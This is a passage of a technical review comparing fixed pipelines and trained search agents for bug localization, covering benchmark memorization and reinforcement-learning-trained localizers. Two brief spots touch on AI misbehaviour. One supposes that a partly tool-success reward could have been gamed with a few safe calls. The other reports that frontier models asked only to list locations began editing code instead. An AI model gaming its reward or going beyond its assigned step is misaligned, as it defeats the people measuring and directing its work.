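| issues from seven other popular Python projects (245) | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| issues from C# projects (75) | 25.1% | 12.1% |

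The version of GPT-4o that Agentless used was one of the ten models, and it wrote the right path for 62% of Verified issues. In Agentless, the same model found the right file for 78.7% of Lite issues when it could see all the file names and pick several. The two tests use different issues, but a good part of Agentless's success at finding files could have come from recall.

Liang and colleagues see two kinds of memorization here, of individual benchmark issues and of the projects they come from. The evidence is stronger for the first, because scores drop by 13 to 17 points between older SWE-bench issues and newer ones from the same projects. Human screening for clear issues can't explain much of that drop, since models score nearly as well on older issues outside the screened Verified set. Newer issues could still be harder for other reasons, such as files that developers added or moved after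 the models' training.

The evidence for the second kind depends on which of the paper's numbers are right. In the chart, newer issues from the SWE-bench projects score 43% to 59%, no higher than issues from outside projects such as NumPy and pandas, so the SWE-bench projects seem to have no advantage. The text gives 50% to 68% for the same newer issues, which would mean the SWE-bench projects do have an advantage. In either case, NumPy and pandas are also famous, so the comparison can't show what the scores would be on unknown code.

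The C# scores are much lower, although the projects have about as many files and the issues are longer. Models may have memorized less C# code, or C# paths may be harder to write out exactly. A pipeline that shows the model a list of names would avoid the second problem.

### How much does searching add?

Tamoyan and colleagues ran a similar test as part of the experiment that hid paths from SHERLOC. Using Qwen3-235B on Verified, they took away the tools and the folder tree as well:

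| What the model had | Recall@1 |
|---|---|
| issue text only, with paths hidden | 57.86% |
| tools and folder tree, with paths hidden in the issue | 79.96% |
| everything | 81.27% |

They checked 50 of the correct text-only answers by hand. In most of them, the model had recognized a well-known library interface or an error message specific to one module. They read this as general familiarity with the projects, not as proof that the model had memorized individual issues.

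The share of files found from text alone varies a lot between projects. It was 87.5% for Requests and 85.3% for scikit-learn, but 33.3% for both Pylint and seaborn. The figures for Requests, Pylint and seaborn are rough because Verified has at most ten issues from each. Verified has 32 issues from scikit-learn, and the Codex agent described earlier found every gold file for all of them. At least some of that perfect score probably reflects what the model already knew.

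Restoring the tools and the folder tree added 22 points, which Tamoyan and colleagues treat as an estimate of what exploration contributes beyond familiarity. SHERLOC's other 58 points don't necessarily come from memory, because a model that had never seen Django could still search for "E015" and find `base.py`. Search alone would recover many of the same files. Memory can also improve search, because a model that knows a project has a better idea of what to look for. Tamoyan and colleagues accept that only a test on code the model has never seen would separate the effects of search and memory.

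### Renaming the code

If a model relies on remembered names, changing those names should make its task harder. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by disguising the projects in Verified without changing what the code does.

The researchers made four kinds of change. The first rewords the issue. The second consistently renames the project's own files, folders, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere, including in the issue, so a text search for a class named in the issue still works. The third reorders functions within files, and the fourth rewrites code near the fault in an equivalent form. They ran the projects' tests to check that the last two left the bug in place and broke nothing else.

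All the runs used mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Resolved, original code | Resolved, names changed | Resolved, all four changes | Average actions, original → all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20.5 → 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11.3 → 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 → 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 51.0 → 92.4 |

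Resolve rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini's drop was the largest, but it was measured on a different set of issues, the 300 with the strongest signs that models had seen them in training. Renaming lowered resolve rates more than any other single change and accounts for all of DeepSeek's loss.

The agents also had to search much more. Chen and colleagues classified the actions of DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini. Finding and understanding code accounted for 81.6% to 83.6% of the extra actions, and edits and tests made up the rest. On django-11999, in which Django overwrites a user-defined method, an agent reached the same patch both times but needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones. Both models also read about 3.5 times as many tokens per issue on the disguised code. Agents may therefore use many more tokens on unfamiliar projects than the cost comparisons show.

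An agent can respond to unfamiliar names by searching longer. DeepSeek doubled its actions and kept 92% of its resolve rate, while GPT-5.4-mini searched far less and kept 76%. A pipeline that goes from file names to skeletons takes the same few steps whatever the names are, so it might lose more, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one.

These drops may also have occurred because the new names describe the code less well. In the disguised Django, `db/models/fields` became `storage_engine/object_models/entries`, which would slow down a human newcomer too. Chen and colleagues checked for this on 110 issues from after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model fixed 17.27% of them with either set of names. That is only 19 issues, so a loss in proportion to the one on Verified would have been four or five, which chance could hide. The number of actions is more convincing evidence, because it rose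 by 8% on the new issues and by 76% on Verified. If poor names were the main problem, the new issues should have needed many more actions as well.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed Verified more aggressively in *RepoMirage*. They renamed the file to be fixed, put decoy files near it, routed its imports through a chain of four other files and moved its constants into separate data files. With mini-SWE-agent, the average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Much of this drop is weak evidence of reliance on memory, since decoys and long import chains make any codebase harder to follow.

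Their count of files opened on the original issues is more relevant. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the issues it fixed, and three or fewer in 88.0%. These short searches could result from memory, hints in the issue or a single good text search, but they show that a high score on Verified often requires very little exploration.

#### Remembering the fix

Models may remember the repairs too. Liang and colleagues showed models the code just above each place that the developers changed, but not the issue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one block of the official fix word for word on 31.6% of Verified issues, though some of these blocks may have been short enough to guess. A remembered patch also has to go in the right place, and *BenchChecker* includes cases where a model knew the patch but failed because it located the wrong code.

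Xia and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that GPT-4o might have seen the official fixes, but noted that rival systems used similar models and that the SWE-bench paper had found no significant difference in performance between issues from before and after GPT-4's training cutoff. Using similar models makes the comparison fair only if every design benefits equally from what the model remembers. The SWE-bench result is weak reassurance, because GPT-4 with simple retrieval fixed only eight of the 300 Lite issues, so few that a difference would be hard to detect.

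In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of Verified. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of 138 frequently failed problems had tests that reject correct fixes. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability and stopped using it.

### Pipelines and agents on other code

If names-first pipelines depend more on familiarity than agents do, their results should fall further than agents' on code that models know less well. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) comes closest to testing this. It ran nine models in Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenHands on the 500 Python issues of SWE-bench Verified and on 1,632 issues in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++.

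The table gives the number of issues resolved, calculated from the published percentages. "Best agent" is whichever of SWE-agent and OpenHands did better with that model on that set, which slightly favours the agents.

| Model | Python: Agentless | Python: best agent | Other languages: Agentless | Other languages: best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 181 | 128 | 62 | 47 |
| o1 | 241 | 144 | 103 | 92 |
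| o3-mini | 232 | 143 | 61 | 86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 212 | 195 | 78 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 223 | 261 | 78 | 151 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 205 | 139 | 77 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 211 | 130 | 96 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 134 | 43 | 41 | 21 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 131 | 62 | 35 | 42 |

On Python, Agentless beats both agents with eight of the nine models. In the other languages, it leads with only five, one of them by a single issue. Across all nine models combined, Agentless resolves 42% more issues than the best agent on Python but 10% fewer in the other languages.

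The inference predicts this pattern, but the changes needed to support new languages could also produce it. The researchers gave the model complete files instead of skeletons, a change that had slightly hurt GPT-4o in Agentless's own tests. They also removed the step that uses tests to choose among candidate patches. On Lite, that step had raised Agentless's fixes from 77 to 96, so if the Python runs kept it, its removal could explain much of the lost lead.

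The agents also had technical problems. SWE-agent with DeepSeek-R1 fixed 2.0% of the Python issues and 9.4% of the Java ones, which suggests that something other than search went wrong on Python. The projects in the other languages include popular ones such as ripgrep and Express, so the models have some familiarity with them.

The overall drop is too large for familiarity alone to explain. No combination of model and system resolved more than 10% of the issues outside Python. Fixes in the other languages are also bigger. A medium-difficulty fix changes an average of 14 lines in Python, 36 in Java and 114 in Rust. These resolve rates are out of date. On a newer multilingual set, *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports an average of 40.0% for SWE-agent and 37.2% for OpenHands, both with GPT-5.5.

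ContextBench, a later comparison with many tasks in languages other than Python, also found Agentless worse than agents at finding code, this time with GPT-5. But it didn't include a matching run on familiar Python issues, so it can't show whether the gap widens on less familiar code.

Testing on recent issues also limits what a model could have memorized. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) ran Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenHands on such issues and measured both file-level localization and repairs. It allowed SWE-agent up to 100 model calls and OpenHands up to 60 rounds per issue, but limited Agentless to one set of locations and one patch, so the repair results are a poor measure of what the full Agentless pipeline could do. The file-level scores are a fairer comparison because Agentless normally chooses its files only once.

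SWE-bench Pro could be a stricter test. It draws on 41 repositories that are either commercial or under the GPL, an open-source licence, to try to keep its issues out of training data. According to *A^2Agent* (2026), the average fix changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. Fixes of that size are hard for any system, so a low score on SWE-bench Pro wouldn't show that a system had relied on memory. A more informative test would be whether the gap between Agentless and an agent using the same model is wider there than on Verified.

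## Do stronger and better-trained models change the answer

One argument for fixed pipelines in 2024 was that language models used tools clumsily and rarely recovered from their own mistakes. That argument should be getting weaker, because developers now train models to use tools over long sessions.

### What developers used to test their own models

A developer publishing a coding score for a new model has to choose a scaffold, and has good reason to choose one that suits the model. OpenAI chose Agentless for GPT-4o and o1 in 2024. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) and, later, *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) list SWE-bench Verified scores that show which scaffolds developers chose next.

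| Developer | Scores in a pipeline | Scores in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview 41.3%, o1 48.9%, o3-mini 49.3% | o3 69.1%, GPT-5 74.9% |
| DeepSeek | V3 42.0%, R1 49.2%, R1 (May 2025 version) 57.6% | V3.1 66.0% |
| Anthropic | – | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49.0%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.3%, Claude Sonnet 4 72.7% |

By September 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek had switched to their own agents. Anthropic had used an agent since at least October 2024. The lists don't always make clear who ran a test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also has an Agentless score, which one list credits to Xia and colleagues and the other to Anthropic.

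Neither list gives the developers' reasons, but Wei and colleagues say they used a pipeline for their own model because agents need a capable model that follows instructions well, while a pipeline emphasizes editing code. That could also explain why Agentless suited early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which could think at length within one answer but may have had little training with tools. In the Multi-SWE-bench tests, both models fixed far more Python issues with Agentless than with an agent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with an agent.

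The agent scores in the table are higher, but the models are mostly newer too. Results for a single model are more informative. With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 38.8% of Verified issues and SWE-agent 23.2%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless resolved 50.8%, Anthropic's agent 49.0% and OpenHands 53.0%. So the pipeline's large lead had gone by the end of 2024, at least with this model, even though Agentless chose among forty patches per issue and Anthropic's agent had a single attempt. (The list also has 33.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent, probably from an earlier release of the model.)

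### Learning to search by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to search. The model attempts the same issue several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. In a common version called GRPO, an attempt with reward *R* gets the advantage

*A* = (*R* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training strengthens the choices in attempts with a positive *A* and weakens those in attempts with a negative one.

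Training localization this way takes little compute because the program only has to compare a list of names with the gold patch, whereas to score a repair it would have to run the project's tests after every attempt.

In *One Tool Is Enough*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained RepoNavigator, a localizer whose only tool is `jump`. The model names a symbol that appears in a file, and the tool returns the symbol's definition. On django-12858, the model could jump from the faulty condition in `_check_ordering` to the definition of `get_transform`. It can't search for text such as "E015", so it needs a starting point. Zhang and colleagues gave every system they tested, including Agentless, a file and a function to start from. Ordinary issues don't come with a starting point, so the paper's scores aren't comparable with those in earlier sections.

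With *P* as the set of predicted locations, *G* as the gold locations and *S* as the share of tool calls that worked, the reward is

*R* = ½ · 2|*P* ∩ *G*| / (|*P*| + |*G*|) + ½ · *S*

Half of the reward is the F1 score for the issue, and the other half is the share of tool calls that succeeded. If the F1 is 0.4 and nine of ten calls worked, the reward is 0.65. The second half doesn't measure whether the model found the bug, and it could have taught the model to make only a few safe calls, but the number of successful calls rose during training.

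The training set had about 4,000 issues from the public collection SWE-smith, excluding any on which the smallest model scored zero in all 16 trial attempts. No stronger model supplied example searches. The table compares RepoNavigator with Agentless on Verified, using three sizes of the same Qwen2.5 model.

| Model size | Function F1: Agentless | Function F1: untrained → trained | File recall: Agentless | File recall: untrained → trained |
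|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 15.3 | 16.2 → 27.5 | 63.0 | 42.4 → 50.6 |
| 14B | 16.1 | 25.6 → 29.2 | 75.7 | 59.0 → 61.6 |
| 32B | 27.3 | 27.1 → 34.1 | 78.9 | 63.1 → 67.3 |

After training, RepoNavigator beats Agentless on function F1 by 7 to 13 points, but Agentless still finds more of the gold files at every model size because it returns a longer list. Zhang and colleagues consider recall alone an unfair measure. However, when a system passes its list to a separate repair step, a missing file does more damage than an extra one.

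Training RepoNavigator led to only one or two more fixed issues. Zhang and colleagues followed each search with Agentless's repair steps, using the 14B model. With Agentless's own search, 10.1% of issues were fixed, compared with 14.7% for the untrained RepoNavigator and 15.0% for the trained one. Nearly all of the improvement over Agentless therefore came from changing the search design.

#### The same systems on less familiar code

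Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison proposed in the previous section, testing Agentless and an agent with the same model on both Verified and SWE-bench Pro. With the 32B model, Agentless's file recall was 15.9 points higher than the untrained RepoNavigator's on Verified but 7.2 points lower on Pro's Python issues. With the two smaller models, Agentless also did worse relative to RepoNavigator on Pro than on Verified. This would be expected if a pipeline that starts from file names depends more on familiar code than an agent does.

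This comparison is weaker evidence about agents in general. LocAgent's file recall with the 32B model fell from 79.4% to 25.7%, while Agentless's fell only from 78.9% to 43.1%. The entry point may also have helped RepoNavigator more than the others, since its only tool follows links from code it already has.

### Rewarding each discovery

An ordinary GRPO reward gives every step in a search the same credit. An agent that opens the right function and then names the wrong one in its answer can score no better than an agent that never got close. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *A2Agent*, found that in over 40% of the failures of the systems they compared, the agent had seen a gold location but left it out of its answer.

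Their localizer, A²Agent, therefore earns a reward during the search. The reward for each turn is the sum of the shares of gold files, gold classes or modules, and gold functions that the agent sees for the first time. If a turn reveals the only gold file, the only gold class and one of two gold functions, the reward is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The final answer earns the sum of its F1 scores at the three levels, plus up to one point for the share of discovered gold locations that it includes.

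Kim and colleagues also compare each tool call with others the model made after the same one or two preceding calls. This should show whether a particular search was a good idea in that situation. But removing these comparisons lowered the 8B model's file F1 by only 1.1 points. This is consistent with He and colleagues' difficulty in linking any single step to the outcome.

The training data came from 2,438 SWE-Gym issues. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate 1,410 successful searches by a larger Qwen model. The next table shows results on Verified. Qwen3-4B did the search in every row except the last, and a larger Qwen model wrote the patches.

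| Search | File F1 | Function F1 | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 44.7 | 20.5 | 29.1% |
| OpenHands with only a shell, untrained | 49.7 | 13.3 | not tested |
| LocAgent, untrained | 49.1 | 25.8 | 31.8% |
| A²Agent, trained | 72.6 | 38.6 | 38.1% |
| gold locations supplied | – | – | 45.9% |

LocAgent is the closest thing to an untrained A²Agent, because A²Agent borrows much of LocAgent's tool set. By that comparison, training adds roughly 23 points of file F1. Using A²Agent instead of Agentless for localization also raised the share of issues fixed by 9 percentage points, over half of what perfect localization would have added. This is much stronger evidence that search training helps repairs than RepoNavigator's gain of one or two issues. Some of A²Agent's gain may come from its extra tools, which include file summaries and a search of past code changes.

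### Is it better to train the search or wait for a better model?

A third trained localizer, RepoSearcher, shows how much the answer depends on the underlying model. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained this search agent in *Tool-integrated Reinforcement Learning for Repo Deep Search*. The conference version, *Enhancing Issue Localization Agent with Tool-Interactive Training*, describes the two stages of their method, ToolTrain, as fine-tuning on selected successful searches and then reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the searches used for fine-tuning.

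In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this training raised the file recall of RepoSearcher's 32B version from 66.6% to 89.3%, compared with 78.9% for Agentless. Function recall rose from 18.8% to 69.5%. The larger teacher model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about the same in the same scaffold, with 89.7% file recall and 66.8% function recall.

Yet SHERLOC beat ToolTrain-32B by 7.0 points of recall@1 without search training. Tamoyan and colleagues used a Qwen3 model with long reasoning for SHERLOC, while ToolTrain started from the older Qwen2.5. A newer general model can apparently make up for a lack of search training, though the scaffolds also differ, and recall@1 counts only the first of the several files ToolTrain lists.

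The strongest general models need even less help. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only a shell had a function F1 of 61.8 on Verified, while A²Agent's best trained model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 41.0. On SWE-bench Pro, the scores were 42.3 and 30.6. A developer who can afford a leading model therefore probably doesn't need a specially trained searcher. Search training may still be useful, because the models differ greatly in size and price.

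A tool set that helps a small model can limit a strong one. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B model with three search tools in addition to `jump`, its function-level overlap with the gold patch fell from 24.3% to 13.7%. They conclude that fewer, more capable tools work better. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a function F1 of only 43.6 with `jump`, even when given an entry point, 18 points lower than with a shell. Claude's two scores come from separate papers with different prompts, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large.

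A shell may be enough for small models too, once trained to use it. CodeScout (Sutawika et al., 2026) is a set of models trained by reinforcement learning to search with a Unix terminal. Its 4B version has a function F1 of 29.0 on SWE-bench Pro. A²Agent's 4B version, which uses a code graph, two search indexes and file summaries, has 29.2.

Strong models can also be hard to use as a single step in a pipeline. When Kim and colleagues first asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in OpenHands, to list bug locations, the models scored almost zero. After the researchers removed the models' ability to edit code, file F1 rose to 78.2 and 82.0. The models had presumably started fixing the bug instead of returning a list.

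### Training on pipeline steps first

So far, the pipeline and the agent have been alternatives. Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, used one as preparation for the other.

Yang and colleagues started from the problem that agents are hard to train, because a run can last dozens of turns and the only clear signal is whether the final patch passes its tests. A pipeline splits the same work into questions that a program can check one at a time, so a model could practise finding files and editing code that way before it has to manage a long session.

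Wei and colleagues had already trained a model this way for SWE-RL, using a simplified pipeline called Agentless Mini. It keeps only the first of Agentless's narrowing steps, choosing files by name. The model then receives those files in full and has to find the faulty lines while writing the patch. During training, a wrongly formatted answer scored −1, and any other answer scored between 0 and 1 according to how closely its text matched the developers' patch. The model never practised picking files during this training but could still do it. The resulting 70B Llama model resolved 41.0% of Verified issues, choosing among 500 patches for each.

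Kimi-Dev's pipeline is similarly short. The model plays two roles, one that fixes the bug and one that writes a test for it, and each role first picks files and then edits them. Its training had three stages:

1. The model read about 150 billion tokens of material based on GitHub issues and code changes, much of it laid out as pipeline steps.
2. It imitated worked examples by DeepSeek-R1.
3. It practised editing by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the tests gave the right result and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues left file selection out of this stage because the model was already good at it.

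In the pipeline, Kimi-Dev resolved 60.4% of Verified issues by using forty tests to choose among forty patches, the best result for a pipeline at the time. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 5,016 recorded SWE-agent runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As an agent, the fine-tuned model resolved 48.6% with one attempt per issue.

Most of that 12-point drop comes from differences in sampling. With one patch and one test, the pipeline resolved 48.0% of issues, about the same as the agent. At least one of the agent's ten attempts passed the hidden tests on 74.0% of issues, while the pipeline needed thirty attempts to reach 73.8%.

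#### Did the pipeline skills carry over?

Yang and colleagues compared four starting points for agent training: the original Qwen model and Kimi-Dev after each of its three training stages. The finished Kimi-Dev matched the original model's best agent score with about one forty-eighth as much agent training data. It also kept solving more issues as the turn limit rose past 70, while the original model levelled off at around 50 turns.

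This is good evidence that the training as a whole helped, but it is less clear that the pipeline part was responsible. The first stage included about 20 billion tokens of synthetic data containing reasoning and agent-style interactions, repeated four times, which accounts for about 80 of the 150 billion tokens. After training on 200 agent runs, the version that had completed only this first stage also did about as well as the finished one. A proper test would need a version trained without the agent-style data.

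Yang and colleagues also measured patches rather than search. They counted how many issues the agent would have resolved if it had submitted its first fix before retesting it. The count over three runs rose from 484 with the original model to 605 with the finished one. Better localization may have contributed to the increase, but the experiment doesn't separate it from better editing.

### Temporary help or lasting structure?

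One reading of this history is that hand-built structure makes up for weak models and should disappear as they improve. Wei and colleagues come close to this view of their own system, writing that its "external structure" stops the model from learning through feedback and from considering the whole problem. They plan to train an agent instead. The developers' switch to agents fits this reading, and so does ContextBench's finding that elaborate scaffolds add little to a search with GPT-5. Agentless Mini and Kimi-Dev also simplify the pipeline by dropping the steps that choose functions and lines before the repair.

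Alternatively, structure may remain useful for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The most obvious would be lower token use and shorter running time, but the evidence is mixed. With Qwen3-4B, Agentless read 8,200 tokens per issue and A²Agent read 76,800, and A²Agent took almost three times as long. But a well-trained agent with a narrow tool can use fewer tokens than a pipeline. On SWE-bench Pro, RepoNavigator used 2,700 tokens per issue and Agentless used 22,200 with the same model, although RepoNavigator had the advantage of a tool built to start from a given function.

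The argument that fixed pipelines are easier to audit has held up better, since they still leave a short record in which each mistake can be traced to a step. None of these training studies tested how much this helps the people who check a system's work. Kimi-Dev adds some support for using pipelines in training, even if the final system is an agent.

The first reading fits the accuracy results better. Agentless led SWE-agent by about 16 points with GPT-4o and trailed it by about 4 with GPT-5, though on different sets of issues. The fixed order of steps is mainly what has lost value. The trained localizers still have tool-call limits, 12 for RepoNavigator and 20 for A²Agent, and A²Agent's reward still scores files and functions separately, much as Agentless searches for them in separate steps.
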